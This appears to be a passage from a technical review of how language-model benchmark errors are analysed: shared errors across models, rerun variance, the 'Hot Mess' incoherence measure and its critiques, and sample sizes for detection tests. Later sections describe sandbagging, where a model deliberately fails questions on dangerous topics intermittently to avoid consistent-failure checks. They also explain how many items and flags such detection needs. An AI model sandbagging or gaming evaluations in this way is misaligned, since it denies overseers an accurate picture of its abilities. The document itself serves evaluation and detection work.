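Numerical estimates contain information that a table of passes and failures throws away, because they show how far off an answer was and in which direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They measured errors in powers of ten, so answering 100,000 when the truth is 1,000 is an error of +2. Then they split each error into parts:

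error = model's overall bias + model's extra error on this question + residual of this attempt

Residuals from repeated attempts by the same model were nearly uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. Repeated attempts therefore behave like independent draws around the model's average for the question, but that average was usually far from the correct answer. Differences between questions in a model's average error accounted for a median of 91% of the variation in its errors. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

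Different models made similar errors. The correlation between two models' average errors on each question had a mean of 0.83 across all pairs. A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate that figure, and measures that limit their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67.

Some of this correlation could come from the way we calculate errors, because each model's error is its estimate minus the same true answer. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But two forecasters who know nothing and always answer close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both forecasts would be too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't.

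The Fermi study has a milder form of this problem. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if pulled towards a typical value of about a million. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlations were still between 0.60 and 0.69.

Ordinary difficulty doesn't explain the rest of the correlation very well. Hard questions should produce large errors, but if the models were merely uncertain, some would guess too high and others too low. Here they tended to miss in the same direction. An analyst could remove the correlation by adding a parameter for how far models tend to miss on each question, such as overestimating the answer by a factor of 100, but that would only restate the shared error.

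Wrong answer keys explain little of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 questions on which the models largely agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of about 30 or more. Four of the 29 answers could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 questions reduced the average size of the shared error by only 5.3%, from 1.41 to 1.34 powers of ten. This audit would miss wrong keys on questions where the models disagree, but those keys can't contribute much to an error that the models share.

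Whether two models came from the same company made little difference. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for other pairs. Fortuna and Bertalanič mention similar training text and features of the questions as possible causes, but don't claim to know the cause. They tested models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and turned off extended reasoning, so the strongest current models may share fewer of these errors.

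### False signal or common cause

Adding difficulty may have lowered the correlation that Jo and colleagues found by removing a false signal, as in the two-model example, or by hiding a real common cause, as with the random forests. Both probably happened to some extent. If two models' residuals still correlate strongly after the analyst has fitted difficulty to a varied set of models, the two very likely share something that causes errors. If the correlation disappears, the two may be independent, or a common cause may affect nearly all the models in the set. Deciding between these requires evidence from outside the table of results.

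One way to measure a question's difficulty is by how much people disagree about the answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, so Kohli could use the majority label as the answer and the amount of disagreement as the measure of difficulty.

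The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. To see how much of the correlation question difficulty could explain, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, and the correlation fell to 0.06. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the correlation works out to about 0.3 from Kohli's figures.

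This is fairly strong evidence that models err together not only because some questions are hard for everyone, but it doesn't show that the common cause is a gap in knowledge. About half of the mistakes on the 51 pairs came from answering "contradiction" too often, so the models may apply a broader definition of contradiction than the people did.

Researchers can also test shared errors by changing the questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 MMLU questions four times, moving the correct answer to a different letter each time. In the original order, models tended to pass or fail one group of questions together, more than a single ability could explain. When the answers moved, this pattern followed the letters rather than the questions, which suggests that it did not come from a shared gap in knowledge. It depended mostly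 on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A 81% of the time.

Ali then counted a question as passed only if the model got it right in all four positions. The remaining excess was barely significant, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 of the same size. But Ali estimated question difficulty for the baseline from the same 24 models, so this result can't rule out weaknesses they all share.

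Sometimes reading the models' working is enough to identify a shared error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines the six of 198 GPQA questions on which four models from different families were all marked wrong. On two, the models were right and the grader had misread the format. The other four look like real shared mistakes. In a physics problem about a particle accelerator, all four models set up the calculation the same way and got 2,500 revolutions, where the answer key has 3,536. Independent arithmetic slips would have produced four different numbers.

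Researchers can read the models' working to identify the step they share, but this doesn't show where the models learned it. To find that out, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the suspected source, and check whether the shared mistake disappears without it.

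## What repeated runs of the same question show

Comparing different models can show that they share a failure, but not whether any of them would fail again. An analyst can find that out only by running the same model on the same question many times. This is easy with language models because each run starts with no memory of earlier ones. Answers can differ between runs because a model normally picks its words partly at random.

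People are much harder to retest than language models because they learn, get tired and become familiar with the test. Test theorists have therefore had to imagine retesting them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, describe a case in which someone asks a Mr. Brown many times whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washing his brain after each answer. The share of favourable answers is then his probability of giving one. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, point out that even if a real person gives the same answer twice, the tester can't rule out memory or practice.

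Retesting people can still be informative. In *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), people whose answers to logic puzzles varied more were more likely to correct an initial mistake on a retest. But a retest adds one answer per question, whereas Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per question from a single language model in one experiment.

### Two questions with the same difficulty

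Suppose ten equally able models answer two questions, ten times each.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Models passing on the first run | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Passes per model over ten runs | About 5 for every model | 10 for five models, 0 for the other five |

After one run, questions A and B look the same, and an item response model would give them the same difficulty. The other nine runs show that every model passes question A at random, about half the time. On question B, the same five models pass in every run and the other five fail, and something other than ability separates the two groups.

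In IRT, a success probability of 0.5 can mean that every model at a given ability has an even chance on each run, or that half of those models always pass and the rest always fail. Sijtsma and Pfadt attribute the second reading to the psychometrician Holland, whose "random sampling" model gives each person one fixed score. If each model answers each question only once, the results can't show which reading is right.

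This affects how much an analyst can learn by rerunning a surprising failure. Suppose a model fails a question that 95% of equally able models pass, and then fails it four more times. If every such model had a 5% chance of failing on each run, five failures in a row would happen about three times in 10 million. But if 5% of such models always fail the question, five failures are no more surprising than one. The reruns show that the failure is stable, but an analyst who counted the five failures as separate residuals would greatly overstate the evidence for a systematic cause. A failure that recurs on every run can still be noise-like in the IRT sense.

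### How much answers vary in practice

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For the typical model, differences between problems accounted for about three quarters of the variation in single results, and differences between runs accounted for the rest.

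A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly will do so five times in a row 59% of the time, so five identical results don't prove that a model always does the same thing. The figures also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 where they could set it, and they expect more variation at higher temperatures.

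Much of this stability also comes from difficulty, because a model consistently passes trivial problems and fails impossibly hard ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, removed much of that effect by comparing pairs of models on the same questions. In the remaining differences, the noise from rerunning a model was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and typically more than twice as large on a set of 500 mathematics problems. A residual also has difficulty subtracted from it, so surprising failures are probably less stable than the 79.7% figure suggests.

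*ReasonBENCH* (2025) gives a much lower estimate, attributing only about 1% of the variation in results to repeats. That estimate seems to cover only changes that raise or lower results across a whole run. When a model passes a question on one run and fails it on the next, the change would count towards the 25% to 27% of variation that the study leaves unexplained.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

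The most ambitious use of repeated runs so far is *The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. As described earlier, they split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

For multiple-choice questions, they first combined the model's answers over all runs into an average answer, which is a probability for each option. Bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, and variance is the typical distance from the average answer to the answers on individual runs. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

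error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

The sums run over a set of questions. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors on every run, and a value of 1 means none of its errors are consistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on GPQA and MMLU. They tested the first three models on SWE-bench, where a model fixes real software problems and unit tests check the result, and on a set of questions about safety, such as how the model feels about being disconnected. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function.

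On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers ran each question 30 times, using ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and running each set three times, so the runs were not exact repeats. Thirty runs gave stable averages across a benchmark, but not necessarily for a single question. A model that fails all 30 runs of a question could still have a success rate of up to about 10% on it.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

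On nearly every task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues call this their "most robust finding". Difficulty could explain the pattern, since models tend to reason longer about harder questions. The researchers therefore split the runs of each question at that question's median amount of reasoning. The runs with more reasoning had similar accuracy to those with less, but substantially higher error-incoherence.

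Instructing models to reason more, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusually long reasoning may be a sign that a model is undecided rather than the cause of its inconsistency. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts. Repetition can therefore remove slips, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

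The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3 models error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions. In the experiment with small models, bias fell faster than variance as size increased.

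Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably be inconsistent and won't serve any stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents, such as an AI that means to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They still worry that developers could train a badly chosen goal into an AI that then pursues it consistently. They therefore want relatively more research on that problem and on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

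### Recalculating the ratio

In October 2026, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-examined the finding about size. They showed that when a model answers with a single letter, the formulas simplify to approximately

error = (1 − r)L

bias² = (m − r)L

variance = (1 − m)L

Here r is the share of runs that give the right answer and m is the share that give the model's most common answer. L is a constant of about 27.6, which arises because the calculation replaces zero probabilities with a tiny number. It cancels out of the ratio, so for one question

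error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − r)

If the most common answer is the right one, m equals r and the ratio is 1, however rarely the model errs. Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original study's code.

| How the nine answers were divided | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Right eight times, wrong once | 1.000 |
| Right once, the same wrong answer eight times | 0.125 |
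| Right four times, one wrong answer three times, the other twice | 0.997 |
| Each of the three options three times | 0.940 |

A model that gives the same answer in eight of nine runs gets the maximum score if that answer is right, but only 0.125 if it is wrong. When the answer is right, the model even scores higher than one that spreads its answers evenly.

The first two scores broadly make sense if we read the ratio literally, as the share of a model's error that is inconsistent. The first model's only error is a slip. The second model makes the same mistake all eight times it is wrong, and its score is above zero only because its one right answer counts as variation. This distinction helps an analyst sort failures. But the ratio is misleading if we read a high value as a sign of an erratic model, or compare it between models with different accuracies.

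This example uses invented numbers to show how the ratio can rise as a model becomes more consistent. Each model answers 100 questions. It always gives the same wrong answer to some of them and usually answers the rest correctly.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Chance of a slip on each other question | 10% | 5% |
| Expected slips per run | 7 | 4.75 |
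| Expected errors per run | 37 | 9.75 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The larger model slips less often, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high because it has learned most of the answers that the smaller model always got wrong. Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the reported trend with model size.

They then recalculated the results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures:

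- the entropy of the answers, a standard measure of how widely they are spread
- how often two runs on the same question disagree
- how often a run departs from the model's most common answer
- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The other four measures were lower for the largest model in all three families. The same was true on GPQA, both on the full test and its hardest fifth.

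### Which conclusions survive

On these data, larger models give more consistent answers to hard questions, contrary to the ordinary reading of the claim that they become less consistent. But as models grow, inconsistent errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain on the hardest questions, at least for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Both findings can hold because the four new measures capture how much a model's answers vary, while error-incoherence captures how much of its error is inconsistent. The recalculation does not challenge the finding that larger models become more consistent on easy questions.

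The finding about reasoning length is better supported, although Graham and colleagues did not retest it. They object that the ratio tends to rise with accuracy, but accuracy was lower on the questions that models reasoned about for longer, so this effect should have lowered the ratio. Accuracy was also similar in the two halves of the same-question comparison. On open-ended safety questions, where the researchers measured the spread of the answers without comparing them to a correct answer, the spread also generally increased with reasoning length.

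*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument may be able to justify more of a question's options than a short one. The link between argument length and inconsistency would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. The same-question comparison doesn't rule this out.

The inference about accidents and goals is the weakest part. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM points out that a model with very little error could have high error-incoherence, which would be no reassurance about its goals. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that small models' bias in the function-minimising experiment came from a lack of ability, so it is little evidence of what a capable model would try to do. In a reply, the researchers agreed that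 some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured.

Models can also give varying answers because a question is ambiguous or because they have no preference. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and used a language model to group the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. This suggests that strong models are fairly stable on clear questions where the answer matters. It is compatible with the finding that errors on hard exam questions vary, because most of the 175 questions were not hard in that way.

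### What repetition cannot settle

A recurring error may come from a gap in knowledge, a wrong answer key or a deliberate choice, and all three count as bias. Hägele and colleagues assumed that their benchmarks had no wrong answer keys, so any that existed would have made the models' errors look more consistent than they were.

Conversely, an error that appears in only some runs can have a definite cause. Graham and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on insecure code. When they asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. The extra training was a systematic cause, but its effects varied from run to run. The GPQA and MMLU experiments could also hide a cause, because if one set of example questions in the prompt reliably led a model to a wrong answer, the error would appear only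 in some runs and would count as variance.

A sandbagging model could also fail intermittently. Suppose it deliberately fails every question on dangerous chemistry half of the time, at random. It wouldn't fail any question consistently. But if equally able models pass each question about 27 times in 30, this model would pass only 13 or 14 times on average. The analyst therefore needs to compare the success rate with the expected rate, as well as check whether the answers vary.

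None of this is possible when an evaluator sets the temperature to zero and records one answer per question. At zero temperature, a model always outputs the most likely next word. A model that gives a wrong letter a 51% probability will therefore output it every time, just like a model that gives it 100%. Rerunning the test adds little, because the variation between runs shrinks towards zero with the temperature. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs at an ordinary temperature were enough to estimate how much of a benchmark's variation came from reruns, though sorting individual failures takes many more.

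Rewording a question provides a different check from rerunning it. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether models' probability estimates are consistent with one another, puts some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "What is the probability that". This separates inconsistencies that appear under every wording from those that depend on it. An analyst could do the same with a surprising failure, even at zero temperature. If the failure disappears when the question is reworded, the model probably has the knowledge it needs, and the original phrasing may have caused the failure.

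## How many items and models the tests need

Rerunning and rewording can tell us more about one failure, but a slice test needs enough items for an excess of failures to stand out from chance. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that researchers who evaluate language models rarely calculate this number in advance. They usually accept whatever size the benchmark is.

### Counting items

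Suppose we expect a model to fail 10% of the items in a slice, given its ability and their difficulty, and we want to notice if it really fails 20%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the similar problem of spotting a rise in a factory's defect rate:

n = [ (z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the expected failure rate and p₁ is the rate we want to detect. A z₁ of 1.645 allows false alarms 5% of the time, counting only excess failures. A z₂ of 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real rate of p₁ 80% of the time. The result is

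n = [ (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1 ]² ≈ 69 items

For 90% power, the same rates require 102 items.

The formula approximates the number of failures with a normal curve, so it gives slightly too few items here. With 69 items, the cutoff must be 12 failures to keep false alarms below 5%, and a model with a true failure rate of 20% reaches that cutoff only 75% of the time. NIST's correction adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) items, or ten here. With 79 items, the test detects such a model 82% of the time. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* likewise found that, in audits for leaked test questions, the textbook formula is unreliable at the sample sizes it gives.

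Testing many slices increases the number of items each slice needs. An analyst who tests 40 slices at the 5% level should expect two false alarms, and if the tests are independent, there is an 87% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 40. This much stricter threshold raises z₁ to 3.02 and the number of items needed per slice from 69 to about 155. If the slices don't overlap, the whole benchmark needs 6,200 items.

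### Why easy items help most

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 50% to 60% takes about 153 items, more than twice as many as a rise from 10% to 20%. The number of failures varies more by chance when the failure rate is near 50%.

Easy items have a second advantage if the failures are deliberate, because the model can answer more of them correctly and so has more questions it can fail on purpose. The table shows how many items we need to detect a model that deliberately fails one in nine of the questions it would have passed.

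| Honest failure rate | Failure rate when sandbagging | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 69 |
| 50% | 56% | 499 |
| 80% | 82% | 1,944 |

The advantage is limited because a few wrong answer keys can double the measured failure rate of a model that should pass 99% of the items in a slice.

Low failure rates also make it hard to detect a fall in failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many prompts it takes to show that one model gives harmful answers half as often as another. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the comparison needs about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect the difference 18.7% of the time, and none of the eight test suites in the paper reached 80%. The same calculation applies to one model in two settings. If a model rarely gives harmful answers, an evaluator would therefore struggle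 to show that it gives even fewer when it detects that it is being tested.

### Why these figures are minimums

The calculation assumes that we know the expected failure rate exactly. In practice, we compute it from estimates of the model's ability and the items' difficulties, and both contain errors.

As explained earlier, the analyst should estimate ability from items outside the slice. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* has a formula for a similar comparison, between suspect items and a limited set of clean ones. If a test needs M items when the expected rate is known, and we estimate that rate from n₀ clean items of similar difficulty, it needs about

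M × n₀ / (n₀ − M)

With 250 clean items, the minimum slice size rises from 69 items to 96, and for the stricter test from 155 to 408. With 155 clean items or fewer, no slice is large enough to pass the stricter test.

Independent errors in the difficulty estimates do little harm to a slice test, because some items will look too hard and others too easy, and the errors will mostly cancel. But errors in the same direction don't cancel. Suppose we have underestimated the difficulty of every item in the slice by 0.3 units, so an ordinary model fails 13% of them instead of the expected 10%. With 69 items, we would flag that model 18% of the time instead of 4%. With 690 items, we would flag it about 79% of the time, because a test with more items is more likely to detect the gap our error created.

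Shared errors like this are likely in a slice, for instance when many calibration models have the same weakness.

We also need more items when residuals are correlated, because correlation inflates the variance of a slice's total. With an average correlation of 0.005, we need 105 items instead of 69. With 0.02, no number of items is enough, because even an unlimited number gives no more information than 50 independent items, and we need the equivalent of 69.

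### Counting models

The number of items mainly determines how precisely we can measure the model under test, and the number of models in the calibration set affects how precisely we can estimate each item's difficulty. The table gives rough figures for an easy item that a model of average ability fails 12% of the time. The figures come from the one-parameter formula and assume that each calibration model answers the item once and that the models' abilities are known exactly and follow a normal curve.

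| Calibration models | Standard error of the difficulty | Expected failure rate, one standard error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.85 | 5% to 24% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 9% to 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 11% to 13% |

Halving the error takes four times as many models. Takayama and Shimizu found the same relationship when they simulated calibration sets of up to 1,000 models.

The easy items that are best at exposing odd failures are also hard to calibrate. If models pass an item 98% of the time, there is about a 78% chance that all 12 calibration models will pass it, leaving no finite best estimate of its difficulty. The problem is worse when the models are alike. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), a paper on using language models as stand-ins for students, warns that difficulty estimates, especially for easy items, become unreliable when the simulated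 students vary too little in ability.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well common software copes with data of this kind. They took realistic item properties and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks, simulated answers under three IRT formulas, and checked how well four estimation methods worked across 18,000 conditions. The methods were:

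- marginal maximum likelihood, the classical approach of averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values at random
- variational inference, a faster approximation to the same kind of answer
- a neural network method.

The classical methods could be too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable item estimates and model rankings when the calibration set was small or the abilities of the models in it were not normally distributed. Jiang and colleagues point out that AI models' abilities are often skewed or clustered.

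If the calibration models' abilities are clustered, the gaps between clusters make some item difficulties hard to estimate. Suppose half the models are weak, half are strong, and none are in between. An item that all the strong models pass and all the weak ones fail could have a difficulty anywhere in the gap. We then can't tell whether a suspect model whose ability falls in the gap has, say, a 10% or a 90% chance of passing that item.

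With enough models, difficulty estimates can be very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 leaderboard entries into two random groups of 500 and estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU questions in each. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. But the 1,000 entries included only 869 distinct models, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size, so both groups contained close relatives of the same models. The correlation shows that another sample from this leaderboard would give similar difficulties, but a different population of models might not.

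### Discrimination is harder to estimate

Discrimination estimates are less stable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and estimated the item properties in each half. Over ten such splits, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept an average of only 28% of that estimate in the second half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench.

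Part of the reason is selection, since the 25 highest estimates out of several hundred will include many that are high by luck. The other reason is that estimates can grow without limit. If an item happens to separate the stronger models in a small group perfectly from the weaker ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate of the item's discrimination is infinite.

Overestimating an item's discrimination could produce false evidence of misfit. Suppose the software estimates a discrimination of 4, but the true value is 28% of that, or 1.12. For a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the fitted curve predicts about one miss in 56 attempts, while the true rate is about one in four.

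Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dealt with this by regularization, adding prior assumptions that make extreme values less likely. They put priors on discrimination and on each curve's position, which reduced the top items' discrimination estimates to 68% of their original values on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Most other estimates barely changed. They recommend regularization as standard practice because calibration sets of this size will be normal for some time.

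Even with regularization, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could not reliably fit the four-parameter formula, whose ceiling allows for slips by strong models. It was not the preferred formula on any of their eight benchmarks. On several, it fit worse than the three-parameter formula, which should be impossible because the four-parameter formula includes the three-parameter one as a special case. The software had failed to find the best values, which is unsurprising with up to about 5,000 parameters and only about 170 models.

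If 60 of 170 models are strong enough to be near an easy item's ceiling, a 5% slip rate produces about three misses among them, too few to estimate a separate ceiling for each item. An analyst studying strong models' misses could instead estimate one slip rate for a large group of easy items.

### Using probabilities instead of passes

When there are few models, one option is to get more information from each. On a multiple-choice question, a model that gives the right option a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would both normally count as passing. Takayama and Shimizu propose using the probabilities themselves where they are available. They keep the two-parameter formula but replace the 1 or 0 in the log-likelihood with q, the probability the model gave to the right option:

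q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

The same fit can include models with only pass or fail results, for which q is 1 or 0.

In simulations with 100 items, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had only pass/fail results. Adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with pass/fail results. When they started with 100 models with probabilities instead, adding pass/fail models at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier results the same weight as the precise ones.

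The size of the gain depends on how much the simulated probabilities vary. For a model with an expected result of 0.5 on a question, the simulated probabilities varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.5 for a single pass-or-fail result. Takayama and Shimizu based this spread partly on studies of how much one model's probabilities change across repeated measurements. Equally able models probably differ from one another by more than that, since some will be confidently right and others confidently wrong. If every probability were 0 or 1, there would be no gain.

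Probabilities and passes also don't measure quite the same thing. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and always outputs its most likely answer, it passes every time, but its q is only 0.6. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that had both kinds of MMLU results across two leaderboards, and the pass/fail results tended to give higher ability estimates. Converting the probabilities into passes and failures brought the average scores much closer together.

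Many companies don't reveal these probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to record. The proposal is therefore most useful for calibrating items with open models that answer immediately.

Even with many models, the difficulty of some items can't be estimated. The combined MMLU data had more than 6,500 model entries, but 3,697 of the 14,042 questions had an estimated discrimination of zero. On those questions, the fitted curve gives every model the same chance of success, so the difficulty is undefined. The method did not allow negative discrimination, so some of these may be questions with wrong answer keys, on which stronger models do worse.

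### Searching through many patterns

The Bonferroni correction works when the analyst has a fixed list of slices. Often an analyst, or a program, looks through many possible patterns and reports the most striking one, which may be due to chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, offer a procedure called JANUS for checking such patterns before reporting them. It works as follows:

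1. Without looking at the errors to be analysed, list yes/no properties of the questions, such as whether the input is long.
2. Divide the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, calculate the difference in error rate between questions with and without each property.
3. Create decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels at random among the questions. The groups keep their sizes, so any difference that remains is due to chance.
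4. Use the decoys to choose how large a difference must be to count.
5. Check the properties that pass on the holdout set. The difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

For the fourth step, JANUS estimates what share of the selected properties would be false findings:

estimated false share = (L / K) × D / R

L is the number of real properties and K is the number of decoys. R is the number of real properties with a difference above the threshold, and D is the number of decoys with one. Suppose L is 40, K is 100, and five decoys show a difference of at least 20 points. We should then expect about two of the 40 real properties to show a difference that large by chance, so at least 20 would have to pass to keep the estimated false share at 10% or less.

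Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 artificial questions in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a project's code by looking through linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions that needed three lookups and 7.5% of those that needed one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and four combinations that included it. It also confirmed that the error rate was lower when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables.

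A three-step search is harder than a one-step search, so this finding is partly about difficulty. JANUS compares raw error rates, but an analyst looking for failures that difficulty doesn't explain could apply the same procedure to residuals.

The next tests used two public benchmarks. MuSiQue has questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 tests understanding of long texts. The model got 84 of 150 MuSiQue questions and 56 of 115 LongBench v2 questions right. JANUS confirmed none of the 7 properties on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench v2.

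A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows why the procedure is needed to guard against false patterns. Of 34 properties, 20 had a difference in error rate of at least 10 points in the discovery set, and an analyst could have plausibly explained any of them. Only one, a high density of entity phrases, passed an ordinary significance test. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery set, but the difference was only 5 points in the holdout set.

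The decoys may not be necessary. Repantis and colleagues compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard way to adjust for running many significance tests. With the same holdout check, one version of Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six patterns on the artificial questions and none on the public benchmarks. The researchers then shuffled the LongBench v2 errors so that no real pattern could exist. JANUS still reported at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the JANUS rate to about 3.7%.

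### Finding nothing

The results on the two public benchmarks don't show that the model's failures there were noise. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes, planted one real pattern in each, and counted how often JANUS confirmed it. Questions without the planted property had an error rate of 40%.

| Audit | Questions (discovery / holdout) | 5-point difference | 10-point difference | 15-point difference | Difference needed for 80% power |
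|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial tables | 80 / 80 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 75 / 75 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 55 / 60 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

A 15-point difference is large. For example, a model could fail 55% of one kind of question and 40% of the rest, and JANUS would miss the difference more than nine times in ten.

The MuSiQue result should therefore barely change anyone's mind. JANUS finds no pattern about 97% of the time when none exists, and about 90% of the time when there is a 15-point pattern. Someone who gave such a pattern a 50% chance before the audit should still give it about 48% afterwards.

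Larger samples would help. By Repantis and colleagues' approximation, a 15-point difference would pass the final check 80% of the time with about 277 holdout questions if half of them have the property, or about 777 if only a tenth do. The discovery set would also have to be large enough for the pattern to reach that check. But if the true difference is exactly 10 points, it will pass only about half the time however many questions there are, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below the required 10 points as above.

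### When most flags are wrong

A test can have high power and still be wrong about most of the models it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, close to what l_z achieved against selective caution in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' experiment. If one model in 100 is sandbagging, then among 1,000 models the test will flag 9 of the 10 sandbaggers and 99 of the 990 honest models. Only 9 of the 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

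| Models that sandbag | Correct flags per 1,000 models | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The answer probably depends on the test, since a model may be more likely to hide dangerous abilities than to deliberately fail at arithmetic.

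An 8% chance of sandbagging is still eight times the starting rate, so a flag is a good reason to examine the model more closely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe their 10% false-alarm rate as a policy choice about how many honest models an auditor is willing to re-examine.

Flagged models could take a second test. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 45% of the models flagged twice would be sandbagging. But the first test may have flagged an honest model for a lasting quirk, such as being much better at maths than at history, and a similar test would flag it again. If that is true of half the falsely flagged models, only about 13% of those flagged twice would be sandbagging. A different kind of check, such as reading the failed answers, is less likely to repeat the mistake.

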